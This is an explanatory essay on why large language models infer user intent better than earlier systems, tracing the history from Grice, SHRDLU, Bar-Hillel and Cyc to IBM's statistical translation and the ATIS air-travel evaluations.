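# Why large pretrained language models can infer what users mean when rule-based systems could not

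## What it takes to work out what a user means

Since the 1960s, researchers have built programs that take questions and orders in ordinary language. For decades these were rule-based systems. People wrote the grammar, the vocabulary and the facts about the world by hand, and each program worked only within the small subject its programmers had covered, such as algebra word problems, a catalogue of moon rocks or a table of toy blocks. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now work out what most users want on almost any subject without anyone having entered the necessary facts by hand.

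Developers make such a model in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of writing teaches it to predict the next piece of text. This produces a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Instruction tuning then trains it on pairs of instructions and good responses, and preference feedback trains it on people's judgments of which of two or more responses best met a request. Researchers disagree about how much each stage contributes to the model's ability to work out what users mean.

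### Words and intent

Intent here means what the user wants done. *IntPro* (2026), a paper on inferring intent from a user's history, similarly defines it as the goal or purpose that motivates a query in a particular context. It adds that the context narrows the interpretation but may not settle it. Intent inference means working out the intent from the words, the context and general knowledge.

Suppose a user who knows two people called Sam sends an office assistant program the message "Cancel my meeting with Sam and let everyone know." Any English speaker would understand the message at once, but it leaves out most of what the assistant needs. The assistant must work out which Sam the user means and, if there is more than one meeting with that Sam, which meeting to cancel. "Everyone" presumably means the people who were going to attend, not everyone in the address book. The assistant needs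 to tell them that the meeting is off, and the user probably would not want it to make up a reason.

The standard account of how listeners get past the literal words comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice separated what a speaker says from what the speaker conveys by saying it, and called anything conveyed but not said an implicature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives a simple example. Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers, "I have to work." Barb conveys that she isn't going, though her sentence does not mean that. Alan works this out from his own question, the assumption that Barb is answering it, and a piece of common-sense knowledge too obvious to state, that going to Paul's party is not work.

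Grice's explanation is that people in a conversation normally cooperate by contributing what its purpose requires. They give enough information but not too much, say what they have grounds to believe, stay relevant and speak clearly. When a remark seems to break one of these expectations, the listener looks for an interpretation that meets it. Grice thought the same expectations applied to help of any kind. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, not two or six. The user who wrote "everyone" expects the same of the assistant.

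This does not always lead to a single answer. In Grice's opening example, a man says that a friend who works in a bank "hasn't been to prison yet". The speaker might be hinting that the friend is easily tempted, or that his colleagues are treacherous. The listener has to ask which is meant unless the context makes it clear.

### The same request in a rule-based system

Most of the complete systems of the early 1970s processed a sentence in a series of steps, according to the computer scientist Terry Winograd's *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (1974). The program looked up the words in a dictionary, parsed the sentence with a grammar, converted the parse into a representation of the sentence's meaning, and passed that to other programs that reasoned and acted. People had to write part of the system for each step.

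Someone has entered "cancel" in the dictionary as a verb that takes an object, "meeting" as a noun for a kind of event, and "Sam" as a name that points to a person's record. "Let everyone know" needs its own entry as an idiom, because "let" by itself means "permit", and a program going word by word would interpret the phrase as permission for everyone to know something. If the user types "scrap" instead of "cancel" and nobody has entered it, processing stops at this step.

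The grammar is a set of rules for how words combine. For example, a rule in artint.info's *Applications in Natural Language* builds a noun phrase from a determiner, any number of adjectives, a noun and an optional modifying phrase. Rules like this will group "my meeting with Sam" as one unit. But "with Sam" could also attach to "cancel", as "with an email" does in "cancel the meeting with an email", and a grammar that covers both patterns allows both parses. Someone has to write another check to reject the reading in which Sam is the means of cancelling.

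Next the program translates the parse into a logical form, a statement in formal notation. For this request it might look as follows:

```
find m where meeting(m), attends(user, m),
             attends(s, m), name(s, "Sam")
cancel(m)
for every person p: inform(p, cancelled(m))
```

Whoever writes the translation rules must decide what each word means in terms of the database. In artint.info's example, a set of questions about South American geography, "large" might be true of countries above two million square kilometres, a figure that a person had to pick. *Abductive Equivalential Translation and its application to Natural Language Database Interfacing* explains that ordinary language uses vague, common-sense concepts while databases use precise, formal ones, so some questions cannot be translated until somebody supplies an assumption the user left unstated. The last line of the logical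 form above lacks such an assumption, so taken literally it sends a notice to every person on file.

Finally, the program matches the logical form to commands it can execute, such as deleting a calendar entry or sending a message. The software company Explosion likens the user's text to a mouse click. If a programmer has written four functions in advance, including `check_calendar()` and `call_mom()`, the application in effect has four buttons, and the language software only has to work out which one the user pressed.

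The search for a person named Sam returns two records. If somebody foresaw this and added a check, the program reports the problem or asks the user which Sam they mean. Otherwise, it may take whichever Sam comes first in the file.

### Why it worked in a world of blocks

The best-known success of this approach is Winograd's own program, SHRDLU, written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1970. A user typed English at a terminal, and a simulated robot arm moved blocks and pyramids on a screen. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) reports that SHRDLU had a vocabulary of about 200 words and took 5 to 20 seconds to process each sentence. Within these limits, it could find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it in the box, work out what "it" and "one" referred to, and explain afterwards why it had moved something.

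What a phrase refers to can depend on what was said earlier in the conversation. In the second exchange of Winograd's sample dialogue with SHRDLU, the user typed "grasp the pyramid". The scene contained three pyramids, and the program printed "I don't understand which pyramid you mean." A little later the user asked what "the pyramid" was resting on, and SHRDLU could tell which one was meant because it had just mentioned one particular pyramid in an answer.

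This was possible because the world of blocks was closed. SHRDLU's data held the size, shape, colour and position of every object in the scene, and users could talk about nothing else. The program could therefore resolve an ambiguous sentence by checking its data. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two readings, depending on whether the pyramid is already on the block or the block is already in the box. Winograd explains that the parser first tried "the blue pyramid on the block", found no such pyramid in the scene and moved to the other reading. Because the data were complete, SHRDLU could also treat anything missing from them as false. When the user stated that there had been five blocks to the left of the box, it replied that there had been only four. A program cannot make that inference from a calendar, since the user may have agreed in a corridor to meet Sam and never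 written it down.

There was also very little a user could ask for. The arm could grasp, move and stack objects, and the program could answer questions about the result.

Even this small world needed many detailed definitions. Winograd defined "cube" as a rectangular, movable block with equal dimensions. He gave "contain" two senses, one for a box with something inside it and one for a stack with something as a part of it. "Pick up" meant "raise" when applied to a single block, but "put away" when applied to several toys. Users could add some words themselves. One typed that a "steeple" was a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and SHRDLU then built one on request. That worked because the definition used only concepts already in the program. Winograd pointed out that a user could not have taught it "face", as in the face of a block, because it had no concept of a part of an object that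 is not itself an object. He added that introducing this concept might have required changes throughout the program's model of the world.

He wrote that the program knew only "a tiny simplified subject" and that people had to program most of what it knew. Other systems needed similar work for each new subject. Many database interfaces used grammars with knowledge of one domain built in, and *Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering* (2014) notes that their developers had to write new grammars for each new domain. Cyc, a later project to write down common sense by hand, took on that work for the everyday world as a whole. However, *NLI4DB* (2025), a review of language interfaces to databases, finds that the mature ones still rely mainly on rules. A database covers a limited subject, much like a world of blocks, which helps explain why rules are still used there.

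### Weighing one intent against another

Outside a closed world, a listener can rarely prove that one reading is right and has to judge which is most likely. The general form of the problem is:

P(intent | words, context) ∝ P(words | intent, context) × P(intent | context)

The left side is the probability that the user has a particular intent, given the words and the context. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the listener calculates the product on the right for every candidate intent, then scales the results to add up to one. P(intent | context) is how likely the user was to have that intent, given the context, before the message arrived. P(words | intent, context) is how likely a user with that intent would be to use these words in that context.

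This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Linguists use it in the Rational Speech Act framework, which puts Grice's reasoning into numbers. *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) describes a listener in this framework as combining prior beliefs with a model of how speakers choose their words. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) works through an example with three objects, a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, in which the speaker says only "blue". Taken literally, the word fits the blue square and the circle equally well. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle" unambiguously, so in the model such a speaker says "blue" only a third of the time. A speaker who meant the blue square had no single word that identified it, and says "blue" half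 the time. A listener with no prior preference should therefore favour the blue square by one half to one third, or 60 percent to 40.

The same arithmetic can show which Sam the user probably means. Suppose one Sam is a colleague with a project meeting tomorrow, and the other is a cousin with a dinner next month. Suppose also, with invented figures, that the user is four times as likely to be cancelling something with the colleague as with the cousin, and that someone cancelling the project meeting is ten times as likely to write "meeting" and "let everyone know" as someone cancelling a family dinner. The odds are then forty to one for the colleague, or about 98 percent. If both Sams are colleagues with a project meeting tomorrow, the odds are even, and reasoning about the message won't change them. The request is then underspecified, meaning it fits more than one intent even in context,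 and the assistant can only ask or guess.

Both factors depend on an enormous amount of knowledge. In Winograd's example, someone says, "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." "It" means the table if the speaker has just asked for the tool box, and the bottle if the speaker has just asked for the furniture polish. To work this out, the listener needs to know that nobody mends a Coke bottle with tools and that spilled Coke is bad for a table top. The speaker who wants polish could have broken the table, repaired it, and now want to hide the marks, but Winograd observed that such a speaker would almost surely have mentioned the repair. In the formula's terms, the words are improbable given that intent. He listed this kind of reasoning among the things SHRDLU barely did.

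In a rule-based system, both factors are mostly zeros and ones, because the grammar either allows a reading or doesn't, and the database either contains such an object or doesn't. A language model can supply values in between. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) describes CLIPS, a system that uses a language model to score how likely an instruction would be under each plan the user might have in mind. This score is the first factor on the right. The paper also describes Tomcat, which skips the Bayesian calculation and prompts a language model with a few worked examples. Tomcat matched human participants on a test of interpreting incomplete or ambiguous instructions, so a program can do well at the task without explicitly working through the formula.

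### Six ways to get it wrong

The old systems failed in six ways, and these make a fair test of anything that replaces them.

1. Unforeseen wording. STUDENT, an algebra program of the 1960s, could handle "the number of customers Tom gets", but if the problem later asked how many people buy things from Tom, it had no way to connect the two. Winograd called the general trait "brittleness": an input that was almost right, with one word mistyped, made a system fail completely.

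2. Ambiguity that only world knowledge settles. City councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence", or "because they advocated revolution". The grammar of the two sentences is the same, yet "they" switches from the councilmen to the women. Winograd used the pair to show that a translator into French, which has to choose between a masculine and a feminine "they", needs to know something about councilmen.

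3. Tasks nobody programmed. If no one wrote a function for moving a meeting to a day that suits both Sams, no phrasing of the request will produce one. Explosion allowed a single exception to this, turning the user's instructions into code and running it, and advised against trying it.

4. Meaning beyond the literal words. "Can you give me a match?" is a question in form and a request in fact. Winograd could suggest a rule for that one: a question about something the hearer could bring about right away may be a request. "I have to work" is harder, because what it conveys depends on what somebody has just asked.

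5. Facts about this user that the words omit. General knowledge, however large, does not include which Sam this user meets on Thursdays. That has to come from the calendar, from earlier messages or from the user.

6. Failing to notice that an interpretation is unwarranted. SHRDLU stopped at the word "steeple" and announced that it did not know it. That is a loud failure, and the user can do something about it. ELIZA, a program of the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist, had no such check. Given "I am therefore I think", it would reply "How long have you been therefore you think". The simplest question-answering program in artint.info's textbook has a quieter version of the same fault, because it answers "no" both when nothing in the database fits and when it could not parse the question. A silent failure of this kind looks like an answer. An assistant that cancels the wrong Sam's meeting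 and replies "Done" has failed silently too, and the user finds out when the other Sam turns up.

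## Why hand-written knowledge never became large enough

Researchers tried for decades to fix several of these failures by writing down the missing knowledge. If a program could not tell whether the councilmen or the women feared violence, for example, somebody could write down what councilmen tend to fear. Researchers kept running into the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, which is that getting human knowledge into a program by hand is slow and expensive. One researcher argued in 1960 that nobody could ever finish the job. The largest attempt, the Cyc project, began in 1984 and was still going four decades later.

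### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had worked on machine translation since 1951, built the argument of *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) on a short story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and a translator into almost any other language has to choose between the two meanings. Readers of English pick the enclosure without thinking. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable" program could do the same.

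Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research on machine translation, had suggested that a program could settle the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they also use what they already know. To understand "The box was in the pen", they use the knowledge that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. A program that relies only on neighbouring words, and chooses the writing tool whenever "inkstand" is nearby, will get "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

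His colleagues first asked why nobody could simply give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical" because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end.

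An infinite number of facts doesn't require an infinite encyclopedia. As Bar-Hillel himself pointed out, people work out the facts about the chairs rather than storing them, and one stored number plus a little arithmetic yields the whole series. Two practical claims remain: that the finite stock of knowledge people reason from is still too large to write down, and that nobody knew how to make a machine draw the right inference at the right moment. He granted that a machine might conceivably perform such inferences, and said only that no serious proposal existed. The argument works against the methods of 1960, but it doesn't apply to every imaginable program.

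He admitted that he did not know how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he warned against measuring progress by the share of ambiguity already removed. A program might cut the possible combinations of English words for a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty, and so seem nearly finished. He expected the last 20 percent to take many times the effort of the first 80, and a few percent to be impossible.

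The demonstration is an appendix to Bar-Hillel (1960), *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, a long survey with a section criticising the use of statistics. In that section Bar-Hillel objected mostly to wasted effort. Research groups were counting words without showing what the counts were for, and some were deriving grammars from scratch from samples of text when the existing grammars rested on far more text. The section does not show that statistics could never supply a fact about the sizes of boxes. Just before it, Bar-Hillel raised the more serious objection that a program that always prints the most frequent translation of a word will produce smooth text, and the reader may not notice where it is wrong. He therefore wanted no machine to decide on frequency alone. He also doubted that machines unable to learn would ever translate consistently well, which fits poorly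 with his claim about every imaginable program.

### What experts could not say

Expert systems avoided the need to encode knowledge about everything by covering one specialist's knowledge of one narrow subject. Even so, in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) called acquiring domain knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building programs for practical use.

PUFF, a program from Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford, diagnosed lung disorders from breathing tests. Its diagnostic knowledge consisted of 55 if-then rules. One rule assigns a certainty of 0.9 to emphysema if the patient's airways are at least mildly obstructed, the lungs' ability to pass gas into the blood is at least mildly impaired, and two measures of lung volume are high enough.

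No textbook contained these rules. The engineers worked through 100 chosen cases with a lung specialist, wrote down each rule as it emerged, added it to the program and ran more cases. The gaps and inconsistencies this exposed sometimes surprised or frustrated the specialist, as did wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the rules so far. *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge* describes the same routine for expert systems in general, in which engineers get a prototype running quickly, wait for it to fail, ask the expert what went wrong and add a rule. Asking experts for their rules directly does not work well because, in Feigenbaum's words, an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing".

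On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with the specialist roughly 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match counted as agreement. Building it took less than 50 hours with the specialist and less than 20 person-weeks of the engineers' time. But lung function is nearly as self-contained a subject as Winograd's blocks, and the rules were no use outside it. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a paper on Cyc, makes the same point about a program for skin diseases, which contains no information about its own purpose or the fact that inanimate objects don't get diseases.

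Feigenbaum's group also tried to obtain rules without relying on an expert. Their program META-DENDRAL used recorded measurements to work out rules for how molecules break apart in a mass spectrometer, and in some tests it recreated rules that chemists had earlier supplied by hand. It could do this because chemists had the measurements, but nobody had comparable data on everyday objects such as boxes and pens.

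### A million axioms

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought that rule-based programs were brittle and hard to add knowledge to because they lacked a broad base of general knowledge. A program with that base could fall back on it in unexpected situations. It would also be easier to extend, since most new facts resemble old ones.

*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) describes a plan to work from a one-volume desk encyclopedia. The team would enter about 400 articles by hand, each of a different type, along with the common-sense knowledge a reader needs to follow them. Then 10 to 50 lightly trained staff would enter the other 30,000 or so by copying the nearest existing entry and editing it. The entry for Britannia metal, for example, could start as a copy of the one for pewter. At a paragraph per person per day, the second stage would take about 150 person-years.

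The plan depended on new articles eventually needing very few new common-sense entries. In autumn 1985 the average article required dozens. Lenat and colleagues guessed that the number would fall to one for every ten articles after the first few thousand articles, since an article on panthers needs little that the article on lions didn't. If the number did not fall, they wrote, that would be "an interesting finding about common sense".

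The first article the researchers tried to encode was about coke, the fuel. It describes coke as hard, so they had to record that coke is hard for a fuel, though not compared with diamonds. It doesn't mention that half a piece of coke is still coke, or that nobody would make coke from coal unless the coke were worth more. The sentence "Grebes have small wings" had six possible meanings, depending on what the wings are small in comparison with.

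Two other sentences took more work: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Wellington must have outlived Napoleon and heard the news. News of famous people spreads, especially to their enemies. To explain why anyone would tell Wellington, the team ended up drawing a tree of human goals, with self-preservation near the top and curiosity some way below.

*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) later described the target as a million axioms, or statements in formal logic, which would be enough for the program to start collecting further knowledge by reading and machine learning from the mid-1990s. Lenat wrote that he and his colleague Mary Shepherd had begun the task "knowing we had little chance of success".

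By 1995 the Cyc project had its million axioms, roughly on schedule. They had taken a person-century of work and used about 100,000 concepts. Some stated everyday facts, such as that you have to be awake to eat and that you cannot remember events that have not happened yet. Yet Lenat reported only that Cyc was "moving toward the transition point" at which reading and learning would take over from writing axioms by hand.

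### Why Lenat did not start from text

An obvious alternative was to have the program learn from text. Lenat thought this was circular, because a program needs common sense before it can read. He gave the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" and a second version ending "because they advocated violence". As in Winograd's councilmen example, "they" changes meaning, from the police in the first version to the demonstrators in the second. Lenat also used the example of the box and the pen, and a story in which Mary pours water into a kettle and, when it whistles, pours the water into her cup. A translator into Japanese needs one word for the cold water and another for the hot. He concluded that "statistics, colocation, and frequency do not resolve such questions", where colocation means how often words appear near each other.

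In another of his examples, someone types that Huck liked to "rest his bare toes on the warm rough wooden sock". "Sock" often appears near "toes", so a program that counts neighbouring words has no basis for flagging the error. With facts about what people make out of wood, a program can guess that the writer meant "dock".

This is Bar-Hillel's inkstand argument again, and it is sound against simple counts of neighbouring words. Lenat drew a much larger conclusion from it, that people had to write the knowledge down first because learning happens only "at the fringe of what one already knows". He reported no test of that claim, and language models trained on text are strong evidence against it, since they now resolve most sentences of this kind. Still, hardly anyone writes that you have to be awake to eat, because telling people so would confuse or insult them, and in 1995 it was reasonable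 to doubt that a program could learn such unstated facts from books.

### Exceptions

One of Cyc's axioms was that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. But in total darkness you can see neither, and a heart surgeon can see the heart. Nearly everything in Cyc is similarly true by default but false in some circumstances.

At first the team made each axiom as independent of circumstances as possible and put all the axioms in one pool. Later they sorted them into contexts, groups of axioms that share assumptions. One context might assume that everybody present is awake, healthy and sighted and that the light is good. Another might cover a story with vampires in it. Contexts let the program hold axioms that would contradict each other if they were in a single pool. But to use an axiom outside its own context, the program must bring along any assumptions that the new context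 lacks, and people have to do the extra work of writing the rules for this.

Cyc had hundreds of lasting contexts in 1995. By 2023 it had about 10,000 named contexts, according to Lenat and Marcus's *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. Exceptions also have exceptions. Teachers are typically sedentary, gym teachers are not, but a particular gym teacher may be. Each new exception changes what the program may conclude from an older axiom, so writing an axiom down does not finish the work on it.

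### Rules that interfere with one another

The team originally gave every axiom a number for its certainty. Lenat came to see this as a trap. People know that noses are very likely to be visible, but not that the probability is 0.99982. When two rules clashed, builders of such systems would adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place so that one rule took precedence. Because any two numbers can be compared, a number someone chose to settle one clash could also decide others they had never considered. With dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, the scheme became unmanageable.

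Cyc's developers therefore dropped the numbers, except where real statistics existed. They treated axioms as true by default, sometimes noting that one was less likely than another. The program gathered arguments for and against each possible answer and usually ranked more specific arguments higher. Lenat and Marcus give the example of Fred, a Spaniard from Vitoria. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most people in Vitoria speak Basque, Cyc ranks the argument that Fred speaks Basque higher.

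Ranking axioms is workable, but inferring intent requires weighing probabilities, as in the choice between the two Sams. When one consideration favours the colleague and another favours the cousin, the answer depends on how strong each consideration is, and a ranking gives only their order.

Interaction among its axioms also made Cyc slow. A general theorem prover, a program that derives whatever follows from a set of statements, could in principle work on all the axioms together. But Lenat reported that more than a million queries in a row that fell back on it ran out of time, and the team quietly switched it off around 2013. Cyc relies instead on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, up from 20 in 1989. One follows chains of locations to answer questions such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way, and another balances chemical equations.

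People have to write these reasoners too. When Cyc is too slow at a new task, the team shows its chain of reasoning to human experts and asks how they avoid all those steps. This repeats Feigenbaum's interview, except that the expert now has to explain a way of thinking. Storing the facts did not settle how to use them in time, which bears out Bar-Hillel's second practical claim.

### How much was enough

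Cyc dealt rather well with the endless facts that had worried Bar-Hillel. Entering separately that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for every pair among 10,000 common kinds of living thing, would take about a hundred million statements. Instead, the team entered the biological classification and a single rule: assume that two groups share no members unless one is a subgroup of the other. According to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc can derive trillions upon trillions of statements in a few steps.

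It was hard to write down enough knowledge by hand. To decide what to add, staff read random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. For example, if a horse goes into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" is changed to "roof", "its" refers to the barn. From this, a staff member would record that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then try to generalise to animals. They would add that an animal has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it with another animal, each with exceptions for cases like Cerberus.

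All this depended on people noticing what they took for granted, a harder form of Feigenbaum's difficulty. PUFF's engineers could find a missing rule by running another patient's results. Cyc's staff also tested their program with questions, but nobody can draw up a representative set of cases for all of everyday life. When the company tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent and the chains of reporting grew longer.

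Liu's *Cyc*, a 2025 obituary for the project, gives totals of 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars. Lenat and Marcus also report 2,000 person-years, more than thirteen times the 150 planned in 1985, and tens of millions of hand-written assertions. People were still checking every axiom by hand.

New uses of Cyc still required new knowledge. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project that let doctors at the Cleveland Clinic search for patients by typing requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window". The developers had to add information to Cyc and build a new interface.

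Liu concludes that there is no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc, and complains that the company's secrecy made matters worse. The secrecy also makes it hard to say how much each difficulty contributed. But a shortage of axioms alone is a poor explanation, because Cyc ended up with about 30 million, thirty times the number that was supposed to let it learn by reading, and it still depended on people to write them.

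### The case for knowledge that people can inspect

Lenat and Marcus defend hand-written knowledge for a different reason, which is that people can audit it. For example, they ask whether someone who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc can answer by reasoning from axioms such as "People love their children" and "When something makes you happy, you smile", and then list every step and the source of every fact. If the answer is wrong, a person can find the faulty axiom and change it. They contrast this with the case of a doctor who asked ChatGPT for the source of an answer and received a convincing reference to a nonexistent journal article.

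An audit trail is valuable where mistakes have serious consequences. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc searched for chains of cause and effect that might explain why a genetic mutation was associated with a disease. One chain linked a mutation to early osteoporosis through slightly raised levels of active vitamin D, a prediction that researchers could check against patient records.

An argument that can be inspected can still be wrong. Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step independently has a 99 percent chance of holding, all hundred will hold only about 37 percent of the time. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of usually true steps can go wrong. They also concede that Cyc is often not broad, deep or fast enough, and that it handles ordinary language worse than chatbots do.

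They proposed combining the two. Cyc's team had spent four decades writing axioms so that Cyc could learn to read. As a trial, the team asked GPT-3, an early large language model, to translate a question into Cyc's formal language. The question was whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain day. The translation amazed them at first glance, but then they saw that it had the date touching the object. They still thought Cyc might need less work to start from the garbled translation than from the English alone.

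## From hand-built grammars to learned statistical models

While Lenat's team was writing down common sense, other researchers were trying to use fewer hand-written rules. From the late 1980s they built programs that estimated probabilities from large collections of text and speech. These programs handled messy input much better, but most needed examples that people had labelled for the task. In the 2010s, models began to learn mostly from ordinary, unlabelled text.

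### Snacks on Tower Air

Phoenix, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, answered spoken questions about flights in the early 1990s. *Recent Improvements in the CMU Spoken Language Understanding System* (Ward and Issar, 1994) lists some of the sentences it failed on, including "Are snacks served on Tower Air". The grammar contained "snack" but not "snacks", so Phoenix could have handled "are snack served". It also lacked "very", "told", "yeah" and "distances". When the developers saw "Monday" in a recorded sentence, they added "Mondays" and the other days of the week by hand, but nobody had added the plural of "snack". A program like this would treat a misspelled word the same way, as a word missing from its grammar.

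People also speak ungrammatically. *A Learning Approach to Natural Language Understanding* quotes a traveller who starts with "from", hesitates, starts again with "from the Philadelphia airport", and later says "Phileld" before correcting it to "Philadelphia". A human listener can tell that the traveller wants ground transport to Broad Street, but a program that requires a complete parse can't interpret the request.

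Loosening the grammar to admit such sentences worsens ambiguity, because the extra rules give ordinary sentences more parses. Church and Patil (1982), in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity*, pointed out that some quite natural English sentences have hundreds of parses, perhaps thousands. "The block in the box on the table" has two structures, since either the block or the box may be on the table. Adding "in the kitchen" makes five, a fourth phrase makes 14, and eight phrases make 1,430. SHRDLU could check its simulated table to see which reading was true. A program without a scene to check needs information about which reading is likely, which a grammar doesn't contain.

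### Translation by arithmetic

IBM researchers had already used statistics successfully in speech recognition when they took up translation from French to English. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, treated every English sentence as a possible translation of every French one, with some probability. Given a French sentence f, the program looks for the English sentence e that maximises:

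P(e) × P(f | e)

This is Bayes' rule again, as in the choice between the two Sams, with the English sentence in place of the intent and the French sentence in place of the user's words. P(e), the language model, is how likely e is to occur in English. P(f | e), the translation model, is how likely a translator given e is to write f. The formula treats the French sentence as a translation of an English sentence the speaker had in mind. *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1993) calls this "fanciful at best" as an account of how people translate, but it gave the researchers two quantities they could estimate.

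Take "La porte est rouge", with invented figures for three candidates:

| English candidate | P(e), in millionths | P(f \| e) | Product, in billionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door is red | 8 | 0.02 | 160 |
| The door red is | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| The window is red | 9 | 0.00001 | 0.09 |

The translation model gives "The door red is" a slightly higher probability than "The door is red", and the language model gives "The window is red" a slightly higher one. Only "The door is red" gets a high probability from both. The IBM group did not estimate P(e | f) directly because of this division of labour. Their translation models spread most of their probability over jumbled strings of words, which does little harm when a separate model scores the English.

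The language model needed only English text. In 1990 it was a table of how often one word follows another, estimated from about 12 million words. The group tested a slightly larger version, which used the two preceding words, by splitting 38 short sentences into separate words and having it put them back in order. It restored 24 sentences exactly and kept the meaning of another eight.

The translation model needed sentences in both languages. Canadian law requires the proceedings of parliament in English and French, and by 1993 the group was training on 1,778,620 pairs of sentences from these proceedings. Nobody had marked which word translated which. At the start, the program treated each of 58,016 French words as an equally likely translation of each English word, so in "The door is red" the word "red" was as likely to have produced "porte" as "rouge". But "red" also appeared with "rouge"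 in pairs that did not contain "porte", so after one pass through the data "rouge" had the higher probability. On the next pass, the program used the new probabilities to estimate which word had produced which, then updated them. After 12 passes, an English word had on average about 39 French candidates left.

The statistical model learned some translations that were in no dictionary. In the 1990 experiment, the most probable translation of "hear" was "bravo", with a probability of 0.992, because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking members shout "Bravo!" The translation would be wrong in almost any other setting.

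Brown and colleagues wrote that their method used no explicit knowledge of either language, apart from rules for splitting text into words and sentences. But people had designed the form of the models, and that design limited what the program could learn from the data. Each French word had to come from a single English word, so the program could not learn that the words "to go" together translate as "aller". It also treated "eat" and "ate" as unrelated. The French verb "manger" has 39 forms, of which 13 appeared in the data, and the program could not connect the other 26 with eating. A page of hand-written rules would have covered them all, and the group planned to add such rules.

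The first results were modest. On 73 new sentences, with a vocabulary of 1,000 English words, the 1990 system produced a reasonable translation 48 percent of the time and matched the official one 5 percent of the time. More than a third of its output was ungrammatical. Another 15 percent was grammatical English with the wrong meaning, such as "Let me give an example in the House" where the speaker had asked to give the House an example. Bar-Hillel had warned thirty years earlier of errors like these, which give the reader no sign that anything is wrong.

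### Rules against statistics in the air-travel tests

Systems that answer questions about flights are easier to compare than translation systems, because a question about flights usually has an agreed right answer and a translation does not. From 1990 the US defence research agency, ARPA, ran regular tests on the Air Travel Information System, or ATIS. Volunteers planned trips by talking to a computer, and each competing program had to turn their questions into queries to an airline database. Scoring software compared each program's answer with one prepared by people. The organisers did not score questions the database couldn't answer.

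The tests showed developers how well their systems handled sentences the developers had not written, and progress was fast. According to *The Roles of Language Processing in a Spoken Language Interface*, the best system's rate of misunderstanding fell to a third of its earlier level in less than two years. *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1994) reports error rates from the December 1993 round of between 9.3 and 43.1 percent when systems received a typed transcript, and between 13.2 and 46.8 percent when they worked from the speech itself.

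Phoenix had the lowest overall error rate on both, and it interpreted its input with hand-written grammars. Unlike SHRDLU, it used about 70 small grammars, each for one piece of information such as a departure city, and ignored whatever lay between those pieces. Its statistical speech recogniser got at least one word wrong in about 154 of the 773 answerable questions, but these mistakes turned a right answer into a wrong one in only about 30 of them.

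Programs that learned to interpret questions did less well. *Fertility Models for Statistical Natural Language Understanding* (Della Pietra, Epstein and colleagues, 1997) describes how IBM applied its translation method to the problem. The program "translated" a traveller's English into a formal request such as "List flights from New Orleans to Memphis flying on Monday". P(e), which the group called an intention model, became the probability that a user would want that request. On the December 1993 questions that could be understood without the earlier conversation, versions of the program were wrong 17 to 27 percent of the time. Phoenix had the lowest error rate in the official round, 6.0 percent. Some of the gap came from a deliberately crude search, which could choose only among patterns of request seen in training and so could not get about a tenth of the questions right.

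*A Fully Statistical Approach to Natural Language Interfaces* (Miller, Stallard and colleagues, 1996) reports an error rate of 21.6 percent for a system at the company BBN that learned every step from about 4,000 sentences. The test used the December 1994 questions, so the figure is not directly comparable with Phoenix's. According to *Concept-based spontaneous speech understanding system* (Levin and Pieraccini, 1995), AT&T's partly statistical system reached state-of-the-art accuracy in the 1994 evaluation, though Miller and colleagues note that it still needed a substantial set of rules.

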